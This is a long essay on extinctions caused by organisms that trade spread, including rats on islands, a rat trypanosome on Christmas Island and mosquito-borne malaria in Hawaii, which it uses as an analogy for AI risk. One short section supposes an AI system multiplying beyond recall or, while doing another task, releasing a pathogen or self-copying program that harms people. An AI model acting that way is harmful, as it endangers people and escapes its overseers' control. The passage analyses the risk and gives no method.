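# Extinctions caused by rats, chytrid fungus and other organisms spread by human trade, and what they suggest about harm from AI

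## How trade spreads organisms that nobody meant to release

An introduced species is an animal, plant, fungus or microbe that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, to a place it could not have reached alone. Most introduced species have caused no recorded harm. The minority that breed, spread and damage the life of the new place are called invasive species. In *Summary for policymakers of the thematic assessment of invasive alien species*, a review for the intergovernmental biodiversity platform IPBES, Roy, Pauchard and colleagues (2023) count more than 37,000 introduced species that have settled somewhere new and find evidence of harm for a little over 3,500 of them.

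Ships and traded goods have carried rats, mosquitoes, a tree snake and a fungus that infects frogs to new places, where they have wiped out native species without anyone intending it. The danger is greatest for endemic species, which live in only one place, because a species that dies out in its only home is extinct. Many of the victims were also naive prey, animals with no defence against a predator their ancestors never met. Similarly, a naive host has no defence against a disease that is new to its species. *Invasive rats on tropical islands* (Harper and Bunbury, 2015) describes island species that evolved without mammalian predators as particularly susceptible.

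Biologists disagree about what "invasive" means. Some apply it to any introduced species that spreads, harmful or not, and *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* avoids the word for that reason. The Convention on Biological Diversity, the main international treaty on the subject, uses it only for species that also threaten native life, which is the more useful sense in a history of extinctions.

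A secondary agent is something that a first party moves or releases and that then acts and multiplies without further help. When a rat swims ashore from a ship, the crew is the first party and the rat is the secondary agent. The crew may never learn that the rat left.

### The stages of an invasion

An invasion must pass through transport, release, establishment and spread before it does much harm. *Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)*, a study of an invasive fish, describes each stage as having its own chance of failure and counts harm as a further stage after spread.

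Transport fails when the organism never gets aboard or dies on the way. *The spread of non‐native species* (Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues, 2025) mentions extreme temperatures on the outside of aircraft and the lack of food in shipping containers as hazards. People can stop an organism at this stage by inspecting cargo, trapping rats on board, or treating ballast water, which ships take on for stability and pump out in another port. The volume of trade makes this difficult. International trade is the most important route for invasive species, according to Roy and colleagues, and it has grown nearly tenfold in fifty years, faster than border inspection.

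An organism is released when it leaves the ship, crate or cage. *Review of rat invasion biology* (Russell, Towns and Clout, 2008) reports that rats, or possibly other animals, ate much more poison bait at a New Zealand wharf just after ships had docked. The rats may have come off the ships, or the ships may have attracted them from nearby. On one New Zealand island reserve, staff inspect all arrivals inside a rodent-proof room, so that any rodent that gets out of the luggage stays in the room.

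Many organisms that get ashore leave no descendants. In thirteen years of monitoring on St Paul, a rat-free island in Alaska, people found nine brown rats. Six were in traps, and all six were male. A male cannot start a population alone, and even a pair may die of cold or accident before breeding. Resident animals can also keep a newcomer out. Russell and colleagues think that an island with one species of rat may be harder for a second to invade. If so, removing the first may make invasion by another species easier.

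A breeding population may not spread at once. Haubrock and colleagues report that spread usually starts slowly, speeds up, then levels off as the suitable habitat fills, but the pace varies greatly even within one species. House sparrows advanced by between 6 and more than 100 kilometres a year in Australia, compared with an average of 17 in the United States. The slow start can last decades. Roy and colleagues describe a small introduced clam that stayed rare and local in the western United States for over fifty years, until an introduced crab reduced the numbers of a native competitor and the clam became extremely abundant. Water, mountains or unsuitable land may halt an advance. People can sometimes contain one on land or in a lake, but most attempts in the sea have failed.

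The harm an introduced species does also depends on which species already live there. The sea walnut, a jelly-like animal that eats plankton, helped cause the collapse of the Black Sea's anchovies, but it has done nothing comparable in the Mediterranean, the Baltic or the North Sea. Even rats do not always wipe out the animals they live among. *Population Density and Spatial–Temporal Niche Use of Ship Rats* (Perinović, Gojak and colleagues, 2026) reports an estimated 32 ship rats and 2,345 wall lizards per hectare on an Adriatic islet where animals were trapped and filmed. The rats were active mostly at night and the lizards only by day, which may be how they coexist. The study covered only one islet in one summer. Ship rats have also lived around the Mediterranean for two to four thousand years, so any lizards that could not survive alongside them may have died out long before anyone counted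 them. On the Canary Islands, other researchers found remains of a critically endangered lizard in nearly 15% of ship rat droppings.

### Harm that continues after the human act

Hunting and land clearing have also exterminated species, but they end when people stop doing them. Introducing a species may take people a single afternoon, and the damage starts small and grows afterwards. Roy and colleagues expect species that have already settled to keep expanding into new regions even if people introduce no more. They use the term "invasion debt" for this delay, which means that the introduced species seen today reflect the trade of decades ago and the results of today's trade will appear later.

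Nobody directs the process either. A government can ban a hunt and prosecute poachers, but laws and negotiation don't work on rats that have infested an island, so people have to go there and find them.

People often go on helping an introduced species without meaning to, by building roads and canals that it travels along, disturbing land, or bringing in more individuals from its original home. Roy and colleagues judge that changes in land use and climate matter most after a species has arrived. The description of a secondary agent that needs no further help fits rats on a small uninhabited island very well, but a roadside weed less well.

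### A scale of intent

People have spread some organisms without knowing they were carrying them. Ship rats, brown rats and mosquitoes travelled as stowaways. *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* (Bd), a chytrid fungus that infects the skin of amphibians, travelled with animals that people moved for other reasons. It causes chytridiomycosis, a disease that has killed frogs on several continents. Shipments meant to help people can spread organisms too. Seeds of parthenium weed, a plant that can cause allergies, reached several countries in grain sent as food aid.

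People also transported animals that they wanted and expected to keep under control. Sailors and settlers brought cats for company and to catch rats, and some of the cats went wild. According to Roy and colleagues, more than 35% of the introduced freshwater fish in the Mediterranean basin came from fish farming.

Other species were released deliberately. British settlers in Australia released foxes so that they could hunt them. Sugar planters brought mongooses to tropical islands to kill the rats in the cane. Officials released the rosy wolfsnail, a predatory snail from the American south-east, on Pacific islands to eat the giant African land snail, another introduced pest. It ate native snails as well. The harlequin ladybird's use as a biological control agent enabled its spread around the world, according to *Ten years of invasion*. People chose the mongoose, the wolfsnail and the ladybird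 to kill pests, but they were wrong about which animals would die or where the killing would end.

In none of these cases did anyone release an animal in order to exterminate a native species. Roy and colleagues write that people historically introduced many species for their benefits without considering or knowing the harm they could do. Not considering the harm is a different failing from not knowing about it. A sailor in 1700 could hardly have known what a rat would do to an island's birds, but an official who released a predatory snail in the twentieth century could at least have tested what else it ate.

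### The three rats

Three species of rat account for most of the harm that rats have done on islands. The Pacific rat (*Rattus exulans*) crossed the ocean with the people who settled Polynesia. The ship rat, or black rat (*Rattus rattus*), moved west from India with traders and then around the world. The brown rat, or Norway rat (*Rattus norvegicus*), spread from southern China to Europe and from there overseas. Russell and colleagues report, based on when each species reached new islands, that the rats on ocean-going vessels were usually ship rats before 1700, brown rats from 1700 to 1850, and both since. By 1985 at least one of the three species lived on 82% of the world's major islands and island groups.

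The two larger species are easiest to tell apart by their tails. The ship rat's tail is longer than its head and body together, while the brown rat's is shorter (Hadjisterkotis, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2020, *First mtDNA Sequences and Body Measurements for Rattus norvegicus*). The weights in the table are from Russell's *Invading Rat Behaviour*. The litter sizes, which are average numbers of embryos per pregnant female, are from Harper and Bunbury, and the swimming results are from Russell and colleagues.

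| | Pacific rat | Ship rat | Brown rat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult weight | 40–80 g | 70–300 g | 140–500 g |
| Litter size | 3.5 on tropical islands, 5.5 on temperate ones | 4.5 tropical, 5.4 temperate | 5.8 in forest on Guadeloupe, 9.3 near people in New Caledonia |
| Climbing | climbs, mostly where ship rats are absent | climbs habitually | stays mostly on the ground |
| Swimming | 66 m on average in one New Zealand trial | one of nine reached shore in a trial in Tonga, from 5 m out | regularly up to 1 km |

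All three rat species eat mainly plants. On Kure Atoll, near Hawaii, the diet of Pacific rats was 62% plant matter, 30% insects and 8% flesh, mostly from seabirds. The ship rat also eats mostly fruit and seed, but it climbs, which puts prey at risk from the ground to the treetops (Shiels 2014). On one island off New Caledonia, 56% of ship rat guts contained seabird feathers. The brown rat eats the most vertebrate prey of the three.

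Rats are dangerous because they eat so many kinds of food. Dammhahn, Randriamoria and Goodman (2017), in *Broad and flexible stable isotope niches in invasive non-native Rattus spp*, measured the proportions of different forms of carbon and nitrogen in hair from 589 rats in Madagascar, which reflect what an animal has eaten over several weeks. The values from ship rats alone covered the range found across a whole community of native forest mammals.

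Rats cannot swim across oceans, so they travel between continents and to remote islands on vessels, and they can get ashore from wrecks as well as in harbours. Ship rats reached the Pacific atoll of Clipperton from two wrecked fishing boats around 2000. They have also reached islands in the Seychelles in a load of thatch and in groceries. Brown rats can swim between islands that are close together, but conservationists took some time to accept this. When brown rats kept reappearing on New Zealand's Noises Islands after eradication campaigns, people blamed the campaigns, because they believed that a rat could swim no more than 300 metres, or perhaps 600 in warm water. A radio-collared male later swam more than 400 metres between two islands, and with further data on reinvasions Russell and colleagues concluded that swimming was the most likely explanation.

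### How fast they multiply

The growth rate, r, is the number of births minus deaths per head per unit of time, ignoring migration. If r stays constant, a population that starts with N₀ members has N₀e^(rt) members after time t. For example, a population of two rats that doubles every two months has an r of about 0.35 per month. It doubles six times a year, so it reaches 2 × 2⁶ = 128 rats after one year and 8,192 after two.

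Something eventually limits every rat population. The rats on Kure Atoll were crowded, at 50 to 185 per hectare, and females usually had one litter a year, of about four young. At that rate, 100 rats, half of them female, would become about 300 in a year even if none died, but 20 to 30% of the rats actually disappeared each month. New arrivals on an island full of food don't face this crowding. Brown rats occupied all of Frégate, a 210-hectare island in the Seychelles, within 26 months.

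Travel matters as much as breeding. Haubrock and colleagues write the two together as

n(x, t+1) = ∫ f(n(y, t)) k(y, x) dy

where n(x, t+1) is the number of animals at place x in the next time step, f is the number of recruits that the population at y produces, and k is the probability that one of them ends up at x. The integral adds up the contributions from every y. Before there were ships, k between India and a remote Pacific island was zero for a rat, and no amount of breeding in India could make the product anything else. Shipping made k very small instead. After one successful landing the island has its own f, and the ship has no further part to play.

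The corresponding measure for a disease such as chytridiomycosis is the reproduction number, R0, the average number of new infections that one infected individual causes in a fully susceptible population. With an R0 of 2, one sick frog infects two, those two infect four, and the seventh round brings 128 new cases. If R0 is below 1, the outbreak dies out. Unlike r, which measures change per month or year, R0 measures new cases per round of infection, so a disease with a high R0 can still spread slowly if each round is long.

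### The comparison with AI

People who forecast harm from AI cite these extinctions because nobody intended them. An organism that could multiply reached a place where the native species had no defence against it, and nobody could call it back. The comparison with AI has two versions. In one, the AI system is like the organism. People build and copy it for their own purposes, it spreads, and humans become as vulnerable as the island birds were. This version requires AI systems that can multiply and persist without help. In the other, the AI system is like the ship. While carrying out some other task, with little regard for people, it makes or releases something that harms them, perhaps a pathogen or a self-copying program. This version requires only that the AI system release something that can multiply and persist without help, even if the system itself cannot.

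## Rats on islands, from the first Pacific voyages to the proof of 1964

Biologists now blame rats for many extinctions on islands, but this view was slow to win acceptance. Nineteenth-century European naturalists called the Pacific rat a harmless vegetarian, and as late as 1964 some of New Zealand's most respected biologists expected island birds to adjust to ship rats. They had some reason for doubt, because rats usually arrived with people, who also hunted, lit fires, felled trees and brought other animals, any of which could have caused the losses. The evidence is better for more recent landings, because someone had recorded the native animals before the rats came.

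### The Pacific rat in New Zealand

Polynesian voyagers settled the remote islands of East Polynesia between the eleventh and thirteenth centuries. According to *Origin and timing of New Zealand's earliest domestic chickens*, they took taro, gourds, pigs, chickens and the Pacific rat with them. Archaeologists have found no prehistoric chicken bones on some of the colder islands, but the rat reached almost every island. Māori ate the rat, which they call kiore, so some voyagers may have carried it on purpose.

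Researchers argued for years about when the Pacific rat reached New Zealand. Radiocarbon dates on rat bones, published in 1996, put its arrival about 1,800 years ago, a thousand years before the earliest known permanent settlement. In their review *Have the harmful effects of introduced rats on islands been exaggerated?*, Towns, Atkinson and Daugherty (2006) point out that this would require early explorers who left again, or settlements that nobody has yet found. The rats would also have lived among the native animals for a thousand years with few or no people present, so any extinctions in that time would have been strong evidence against the rats.

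The early dates were probably wrong. Rat bones are tiny, and laboratories may have contaminated them. Rats that eat seafood take in old carbon from the sea, which makes their bones look older than they are unless the dating corrects for diet. *The importance of shell*, a study of radiocarbon dating in Tonga and Samoa, discusses these problems. Seeds don't have the seafood problem, because land plants take their carbon from the air. New Zealand had no rodents before people came, so the oldest seed with rodent toothmarks shows that rats had arrived by then. Janet Wilmshurst and colleagues published dates for such seeds in 2008, and the earliest are from about 1280. *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* adds that the first rat damage to the shells of giant land snails and the start of widespread deforestation fit the same date. *Vital evidence* dates the start of human settlement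 to the mid to late thirteenth century, so the rats almost certainly came with the settlers.

People and rats reached New Zealand together, so it is hard to tell what the rats did on their own. The moa, a group of large flightless birds, had disappeared from the North Island by the middle of the fifteenth century, and the last ones in the South Island died out soon afterwards. People hunted moa, and a rat weighing under 100 grams could not have killed an adult. New Zealand also lost populations, and in some cases whole species, of flightless beetles and weevils, giant crickets called wētā, land snails, frogs and lizards. People did not hunt weevils for food, but fire and forest clearance could have destroyed them, and people had also brought dogs.

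Towns and colleagues think New Zealand is nevertheless one of the better places to separate these causes. Its islands lie in clusters, some with rats and some without, and for at least 500 years the Pacific rat was the only rodent there, so ship rats and brown rats could not have caused the losses of that period. Biologists have also fenced rats out of plots, filmed them at nests and measured what recovers after an eradication. This work links the Pacific rat to declines or extinctions of flightless invertebrates, ground-dwelling reptiles, land birds and burrowing seabirds. It is good evidence that the rat could have caused many of the early losses, but we cannot tell from it how many the rat was responsible for.

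### The palms of Rapa Nui

Rapa Nui, or Easter Island, lost its palm forest after people settled it. In the best-known account, which Jared Diamond popularised, the islanders cut the forest down and brought disaster on themselves. *Diet of the prehistoric population of Rapa Nui (Easter Island, Chile)* summarises the archaeologist Terry Hunt's argument that Pacific rats may have contributed extensively to the loss of the palms, and that people used fire to turn the island into farmland. The disagreement is about how much of the damage was done by rats and how much by people.

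Rats eat seeds, so few young trees replace the old ones. There is little doubt that rats can limit regrowth this way, since Towns and colleagues report that they suppress some forest plants in New Zealand. But rats don't fell mature palms, so a forest with rats and no people would thin out only as fast as its old trees died. People with axes and fire can clear it much sooner.

In 2020 *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* compared the record of palm pollen with estimates of the human population. The number of people best explained the palms' decline, which supports the view that demand for farmland was the main cause. But rats came with the people, and if the two multiplied together, damage done by rats would look like damage done by people in this kind of comparison.

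The population estimates are also uncertain. Researchers make them by adding up radiocarbon dates from the island, assuming that more people leave more material to date. *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, published in 2021, found that sampling error and the calibration of the dates could produce all the ups and downs in the resulting curve. None of its models supported a population collapse before Europeans arrived. Its results did not distinguish between its four hypotheses about what affected the population, perhaps because there were too few dates.

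Knowing when the rats arrived would help, but the date of first settlement is also in dispute. *Human Settlement and Landscape Anthropization of Remote Oceanic Islands* explains that early pollen studies put the start of deforestation at about 800, but gaps and mixing in the sediment made this doubtful. Many chronologies now have a small population with little effect on the land from about 800, then forest clearance from about 1200. Sediment from before 800 even contains pollen from *Verbena litoralis*, a plant that people spread. If the first visitors brought rats and the forest stood for another 400 years, the rats did not destroy it quickly by themselves. If people and rats both came around 1200, we can learn very little from the timing.

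### Christmas Island: a rat and its parasite

Christmas Island, in the eastern Indian Ocean, had no settlers until the 1890s, when people came to mine phosphate. Visitors in 1887 described its two endemic rats, Maclear's rat (*Rattus macleari*) and the bulldog rat (*Rattus nativitatis*), as abundant. Ship rats probably arrived on the S.S. *Hindustan* in 1899. Nobody saw either endemic rat after 1905, and both were probably extinct by 1908.

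Shortly before the species died out, people noticed sick Maclear's rats crawling along footpaths. The parasitologist H. E. Durham examined a few and suspected trypanosomes, single-celled parasites that live in the blood. He suggested that fleas on the ship rats had brought them. Some skins looked like crosses between ship rats and Maclear's rats, so the native species might also have interbred with the newcomers until no pure Maclear's rats were left.

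A century later Wyatt, Campos and colleagues (2008), in *Historical Mammal Extinction on Christmas Island (Indian Ocean)*, tested both ideas on 21 skins from museums in London, Cambridge and Oxford. Eighteen dated from 1900 to 1903, after the ship rats had landed. Their labels described six as ship rats, six as Maclear's rats and six as hybrids. The other three were bulldog rats that collectors had taken before 1899. (The text of the paper dates all three to 1888, while its list of specimens gives 1897 for two of them. Both dates are before the *Hindustan*.)

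To test for interbreeding, the researchers read short stretches of DNA from the mitochondria, which animals inherit from their mothers, and from two genes in the cell nucleus, which come from both parents. A hybrid should carry variants from both species, but the six supposed hybrids had only ship rat DNA, so they were ship rats with unusual coats. Six skins are too few to prove that the two species never mated. Still, these were the animals that looked most like hybrids, so interbreeding is a poor explanation for an extinction that took nine years at most.

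The team then searched all 21 skins for trypanosome DNA and found it in six: one labelled ship rat, three supposed hybrids and two Maclear's rats. Five sequences exactly matched *Trypanosoma lewisi*, a known parasite of rats, and the sixth differed by a small deletion. Durham had already reported one of the two Maclear's rats as infected. The team found no trypanosome DNA in the three bulldog rats from before the landing, even after 60 rounds of copying to amplify any traces. The rats' own DNA was still readable, so decay had not destroyed all the DNA in the skins.

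This fits Durham's account, but the sample is very small. Two laboratories confirmed only three of the six infections, and two of those were in ship rats (one labelled as a hybrid), which leaves a single Maclear's rat. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the 1899 landing from a difference between species, because no Maclear's rat from before the landing was available and the team tested no bulldog rat from after it.

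Chance could also explain the three clean skins. The test found the parasite in six of the eighteen later animals, or one in three. If the parasite had been equally common before 1899, and equally easy to detect, the probability of all three skins testing clean would be (2/3)³, or about 30%. Wyatt and colleagues say that the absence isn't decisive.

Most ship rats survive infection with *T. lewisi*, although it can kill pregnant females or end their pregnancies. Nobody can now test what it did to Maclear's rat. Wyatt and colleagues think it plausible that rats isolated for so long had no immunity, and they claim the first verified correlation in time between the arrival of a parasite and the extinction of a mammal. They give two reasons to doubt the alternative explanation, that ship rats ate the native rats or took their food. The island's native shrew was still alive in 1985, although rare,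 and rat trypanosomes would not be expected to infect shrews. Ship rats have also lived alongside Pacific rats on eight of the Marshall Islands, in some cases probably for centuries. The second comparison is weaker, because Pacific rats come from Asia, where other rats live, and were never as isolated as the rats of Christmas Island.

If Durham was right, the ship released one secondary agent, the ship rat, which carried another, the parasite. An inspector who found the rats and knew everything about their diet would still have missed the main danger. The ship rat would have been a reservoir host, a species that carries a disease without dying out and keeps infecting others. A parasite that depended only on Maclear's rats would have run short of hosts as they died, but this one could have persisted in the ship rats until no Maclear's rats were left.

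### Lord Howe Island

The steamer *Makambo* ran aground at Lord Howe Island, between Australia and New Zealand, in June 1918, and ship rats got ashore. By about 1930 the island had lost five endemic birds. Two were full species, the robust white-eye and a small warbler called the Lord Howe gerygone. The others were a thrush, a starling and a fantail, all local forms of birds that also lived elsewhere. A large flightless stick insect vanished from the main island too, though a few survived on a sea stack more than 20 kilometres away.

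Hunting is a less likely explanation here than in New Zealand. People settled the island in the 1830s, and hunting had wiped out several of its larger birds, including a white swamphen and a pigeon, before the rats arrived. The five smaller birds survived more than eighty years of settlement, then disappeared in little more than ten years once there were rats on the island. The rats remained for a century, until an eradication campaign in 2019.

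### Big South Cape Island

Big South Cape Island, or Taukihepa, covers about 1,000 hectares off the south-west coast of Stewart Island, in the far south of New Zealand. Māori families had visited for several hundred years to harvest young sooty shearwaters, or muttonbirds, and they still came every autumn. The island had no rats. It and two tiny neighbouring islands were the last home of the South Island saddleback (a forest bird), Stead's bush wren, the Stewart Island snipe and the greater short-tailed bat.

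Brian Bell and Don Merton of the government's Wildlife Service surveyed the island in 1961, so they knew what lived there before the rats arrived. People already worried about rats on the fishing boats that brought the families and tied up to the shore, and Bell explained some basic precautions to them. *The legacy of Big South Cape* (Bell, Bell and Merton, 2016) reports that one man noticed gnawed potatoes in his hut in May 1963, and that early in 1964 families arrived to find their food eaten and droppings on the beds. The wallpaper was stripped as high as a rat could reach, because the rats had eaten the paste. Using DNA from rats caught at the time, Robins, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Where did the rats of big South Cape Island come from?*, ruled out Stewart Island as the source and thought the south coast ports unlikely. The rats had probably come from further away, but the study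 could not determine where.

Two local societies paid for poison around the huts. Sir Robert Falla, chairman of the Nature Conservation Council, was among those who opposed this. They expected the birds and the rats to reach a balance and wanted only to monitor the island. Merton recalls in *The Legacy of Big South Cape Island* (2004) that such biologists considered predators a natural part of any community, pointed out that European birds lived beside rats, and blamed New Zealand's extinctions on habitat destruction. They also argued that an intervention might change the island unpredictably, so research should first show that there was a problem.

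Most of this advice would have been sensible in Europe, but Merton thought it failed to account for New Zealand's birds having evolved without four-legged predators. The habitat argument also didn't easily explain why hundreds of thousands of hectares of apparently intact mainland forest were largely silent, while an island that people had modified for centuries was full of birds.

Waiting for research did harm because the rats were still breeding. When Bell and a colleague visited in April 1964, most of the birds had gone from the northern half of the island. Officials then approved a rescue, which the New Zealand Press Association's *To Rescue Birds From Rats* announced on 4 August. Gales delayed the team by another two weeks. By the time it arrived, most of the island was silent and the forest floor had no seeds or seedlings.

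| Animal | On Big South Cape after the rats came | Rescue |
|---|---|---|
| South Island saddleback | survived only at the southern end in 1964, then vanished | the team moved 36 birds to two rat-free islands, where they bred |
| Stewart Island snipe | extinct | two males died in captivity |
| Stead's bush wren | extinct | six birds reached a rat-free island; the last sighting was in 1972 |
| Greater short-tailed bat | last official sighting in 1965 | none |
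| Fernbird and robin | gone by September 1964 | none |
| Bellbird and kākāriki (a parakeet) | large declines | none |

Merton recorded 18 species of land bird in 1961. By 1965 eight had declined sharply, and the island later lost five of them. Nobody tried to save the bat, because biologists thought it belonged to a more common species and recognised it as distinct only after it had gone.

The rats also made the rescue harder by eating the insects. Snipe and wrens needed large amounts of live food in captivity, and the team could not find enough. The wrens were small enough to slip through the only nets available, so someone had to drop the net over each bird as it passed.

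This was much better evidence than anything before it. The same two men had surveyed the island three years before the disaster, nobody had cleared the forest, and people had harvested muttonbirds there for centuries. Moving the saddlebacks also served as a rough experiment. Those taken to the two rat-free islands thrived, but another 30, moved in 1965 to an island with Pacific rats and weka (large flightless rails), failed to establish a population.

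Some losses had causes other than rats. People had brought weka to Big South Cape in the 1920s, and the snipe were already very scarce when the rats arrived. The six wrens died out on an island without rats, probably because there were too few of them. Muttonbird numbers around Stewart Island fell between 1961 and 2006, but Bell and colleagues report that the density of burrows did not appear to rise after people removed the rats, so something else was probably involved.

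Merton writes that the disaster convinced even the most sceptical, but this took more than a decade. At a symposium on rodents in 1976, many eminent ecologists still did not believe that rats had caused the extinctions on Big South Cape. Falla pointed to a single ship rat an expedition had trapped there in 1955. He argued that rats had lived on the island for years before their numbers grew rapidly, which would make it harder to blame their arrival for the losses. Bell and colleagues reply that visitors in 1956 and 1961 found no rats. The 1956 visitor caught Pacific rats on a nearby island during the same trip, so he would probably have noticed any on Big South Cape. They conclude that the 1955 rat arrived separately and left no descendants.

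Bell and Merton led the rescue and had taken one side of the argument, so their account of the other side may not be generous, but this does not affect the surveys and dates. Many of the doubters also thought it impossible to clear an island of rats, although people had already cleared several small ones. They took the problem more seriously as the methods improved and succeeded elsewhere. People have since moved saddlebacks to more than a dozen other islands. Merton notes that the International Council for Bird Preservation considered the rescue the first time that people had saved a bird from imminent extinction and restored it to the wild.

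### Why island animals are vulnerable

Many island animals lack the habits that protect similar animals on continents. Merton and Bell's team caught some of the saddlebacks with hand nets at night, while the birds roosted inside the huts. Roosting low down in the dark was safe when the island's native hunters were mostly birds active by day, but ship rats hunt at night and climb. Animals that rely on keeping still or hiding are also vulnerable, because a rat can find them by smell.

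Seabirds nest on islands largely because there are few or no land predators, and they have few defences against one that arrives later. Latorre, Larrinaga and Santamaría (2013), in *Rats and Seabirds*, note that these birds often nest where predators can reach them and that their chicks take a long time to become independent. Species that nest in burrows or cavities seem to suffer most. Rats can enter burrows, and burrow-nesting birds may defend their eggs less readily than birds that nest in the open. But these species also tend to be small, so it is hard to tell whether their nest sites or their size matters more.

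Latorre and colleagues tested whether size protects eggs from rats by putting out 30 artificial nests on Sa Dragonera, a Mediterranean islet where ship rats and seabirds both live. Each nest held two quail eggs of about 12 grams and three hen eggs of different sizes, up to 68 grams. Wire tunnels let rats in but kept gulls out. After six days, the largest eggs were 13 times as likely to have survived as the smallest. The hen eggs were wider, and their shells withstood about 4 kilograms of pressure before cracking, compared with 1.3 for the quail eggs.

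The rats could still eat eggs of every size. The results suggest that, among the islet's seabirds, storm petrels run the greatest risk because their eggs are narrower than a quail's, and that even the largest gull could lose more than 60% of its eggs. But no parents guarded the artificial nests, and a gull can drive off a rat, so large birds that sit on their eggs probably lose fewer.

Slow breeding makes each loss more serious. A sooty shearwater lays one egg a year and does not breed until it is several years old. If a rat takes the egg, the pair must wait until the next year, and by then the rat may have had several litters. Because the adults live so long, they may return to a colony for many years while rats eat nearly every chick, so a visitor who counts only adults will think the population is healthy.

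### Islands where native animals live beside rats

Like the wall lizards on the Adriatic islet, native reptiles on many other Mediterranean islands live beside ship rats. Escoriza (2020), in *Ship rats and island reptiles*, compared the distributions of rats and 12 reptile species on 159 islands in the western Mediterranean. After correction for the number of tests, rats did not predict the absence of any of the 12, even on small islands, although Escoriza had expected the endemic species to be missing where there were rats. One snake was more common on islands with rats, perhaps because it eats them. The lizards can shelter in narrow cracks in the rock and shed their tails when attacked, and one gecko forages differently where there are many rats.

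Escoriza acknowledges that a record of which species live on an island cannot show whether they are doing well there. Two of the endemic lizards live on 12 islands each, all of which have rats, so neither species has a rat-free population for comparison. Lilford's wall lizard came closest to the expected pattern, with rats on only 41% of its islands, but the link was not statistically significant after the correction. As on the Adriatic islet, the most vulnerable reptiles may also have disappeared before anyone recorded them. Perinović and colleagues add that the Canary Islands lizard whose remains turned up in ship rat droppings has declined more steeply where there are more rats.

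Seabirds can persist beside rats too, but sometimes they raise far fewer chicks. Towns and colleagues collected figures from the Lavezzi Islands, off Corsica, where Cory's shearwaters raised chicks in 43% of breeding attempts without control of ship rats, 74% with control and 86% after eradication. On Toro, also off Corsica, the number of pallid swifts fell by 80% after rats invaded in the late 1980s. Rats can also suppress small mammals. Shrews had lived beside brown rats on several French islands, and the harm became clear only after people removed the rats, when indices of shrew abundance rose as much as 32-fold.

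Predation can also vary over short distances. In a second experiment on Sa Dragonera, rats took more than 80% of the eggs from most of the unprotected groups of artificial nests, but took none from one group about 50 metres from a badly raided one. Latorre and colleagues could not explain the difference.

Towns and colleagues wrote their review because people had begun to challenge rat eradications in public. Activists in Britain claimed that the ship rats on Lundy Island were vegetarians and could not have eaten seabirds. In California, prosecutors accused two other activists of trying to sabotage an eradication on Anacapa Island. Plans to remove Pacific rats from Little Barrier Island in New Zealand led to at least five years of argument over the animal's importance in Māori culture and history. Some critics said that conservationists had no credible evidence against rats. Scientists had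 doubts too. Many earlier reviews had found it unclear whether rats had caused the declines, because other causes were present.

The review left out press releases, unverifiable claims, and reports that rats had eaten an animal if there was no evidence that its population was affected. This last exclusion is sensible, because a rat may eat many eggs that would have failed anyway. The remaining credible reports described effects on 173 kinds of plants and animals from 46 islands or archipelagos. The review linked ship rats to declines or extinctions in 60 kinds of native vertebrates, more than either of the other two rat species. Towns and colleagues concluded that the harm was real and widespread enough to justify the cost of eradication.

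They also described the data as patchy, and 89% of the reports about Pacific rats came from New Zealand. The lead author worked for the government department responsible for many eradications there, so he was not neutral, but he did not play down the gaps in the data. Towns (2009), in *Eradications as reverse invasions*, still called the information about rats "surprisingly weak" and biased towards birds.

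Better evidence is hard to get because nobody can ethically release rats on an untouched island to see what dies. Researchers instead study what changes after rats are eradicated, often without a comparable island where the rats remain. The review also counted cases in which rats had a demonstrated effect, so it can show that rats have harmed many species in many places, but not how often they reach an island and do little damage.

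## Bird malaria in Hawaii and a tree snake on Guam, 1826 to 2026

On Big South Cape, people knew within months that rats had arrived. In Hawaii and on Guam, native birds vanished from forests that still looked healthy, and biologists took decades to find out why. Much of the damage in Hawaii came from a malaria parasite that an introduced mosquito carried from bird to bird. On Guam, a tree snake ate almost every forest bird.

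### The mosquito and the parasite

Hawaii had no mosquitoes before European ships came. According to an account retold in *The Role of Introduced Diseases* (Warner, 1968), the *Wellington* brought them to Maui in 1826. The ship had taken on water in western Mexico, and when its crew went ashore for fresh water, they emptied the dregs of the old supply, full of larvae, into a stream. Early in 1827, people living nearby complained of an itch from a new kind of fly that sang in the ear. This was the southern house mosquito (*Culex quinquefasciatus*), which breeds in standing water and can develop in water that is 30% sea water. It spread through the lowlands of all the main islands.

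Mosquitoes alone would have been only a nuisance to the birds. The malaria parasite, *Plasmodium relictum*, multiplies in a bird's red blood cells and destroys them, so the bird may die of anaemia. A mosquito that bites an infected bird takes in the parasite, which develops inside the insect and enters the next bird it bites. Where there are no mosquitoes, an infected bird can't pass the parasite on. The mosquito also spreads avian pox, a virus that causes swellings on the feet and face. Naturalists saw these swellings on Hawaiian birds in the 1890s.

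Nobody knows exactly when the malaria parasite arrived. Warner thought migrating ducks and shorebirds had carried it to Hawaii for thousands of years and that only the mosquito had been missing. Most later researchers prefer a date in the 1920s, when people imported cage birds from around the world and released many of them. *Immunogenetics and Resistance to Avian Malaria in Hawaiian Honeycreepers (Drepanidinae)* (Jarvi, Atkinson and Fleischer, 2001) adds that the few blood samples taken from native birds before 1950 show little sign of infection. But the oldest samples date from the 1940s, so they can't settle the question.

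### Forests without birds

Most of the victims were honeycreepers, a group of more than 50 species and subspecies that evolved in Hawaii from a single kind of finch. In 1902 the naturalist H. W. Henshaw described large areas of forest on the island of Hawaii that had been full of birds a few years earlier and were now silent, although the trees still flowered and the vines bore fruit. He supposed the birds had moved higher up, but he could not explain why.

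The birds' decline had several other possible causes. Settlers had cleared lowland forest, cattle and goats had damaged more of it, and people had introduced cats, mongooses and rats. None of these easily explained why birds had disappeared from intact forest, although predators could have been responsible. On Lanai, where George Munro lived for twenty years, native birds maintained their numbers until a town was built in 1923. They then declined quickly, although the forest remained. Munro blamed diseases from the townspeople's poultry.

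Ship rats were the main rival explanation. *A Reassessment of Factors, Particularly Rattus rattus L., That Influenced the Decline* (Atkinson, 1977) dates the major losses on each island: about 1873 to 1887 on Oahu, the 1890s on Hawaii, 1893 to 1907 on Molokai, 1894 to 1901 on Maui, after 1900 on Kauai, and 1926 to 1932 on Lanai. If malaria became epidemic only after 1920, it came too late to explain the losses on the first four islands. Malaria fits the losses on Lanai well and might fit some of those on Kauai. The silent forests that puzzled Henshaw must have had another cause, perhaps rats or pox, unless the parasite arrived earlier than most researchers think.

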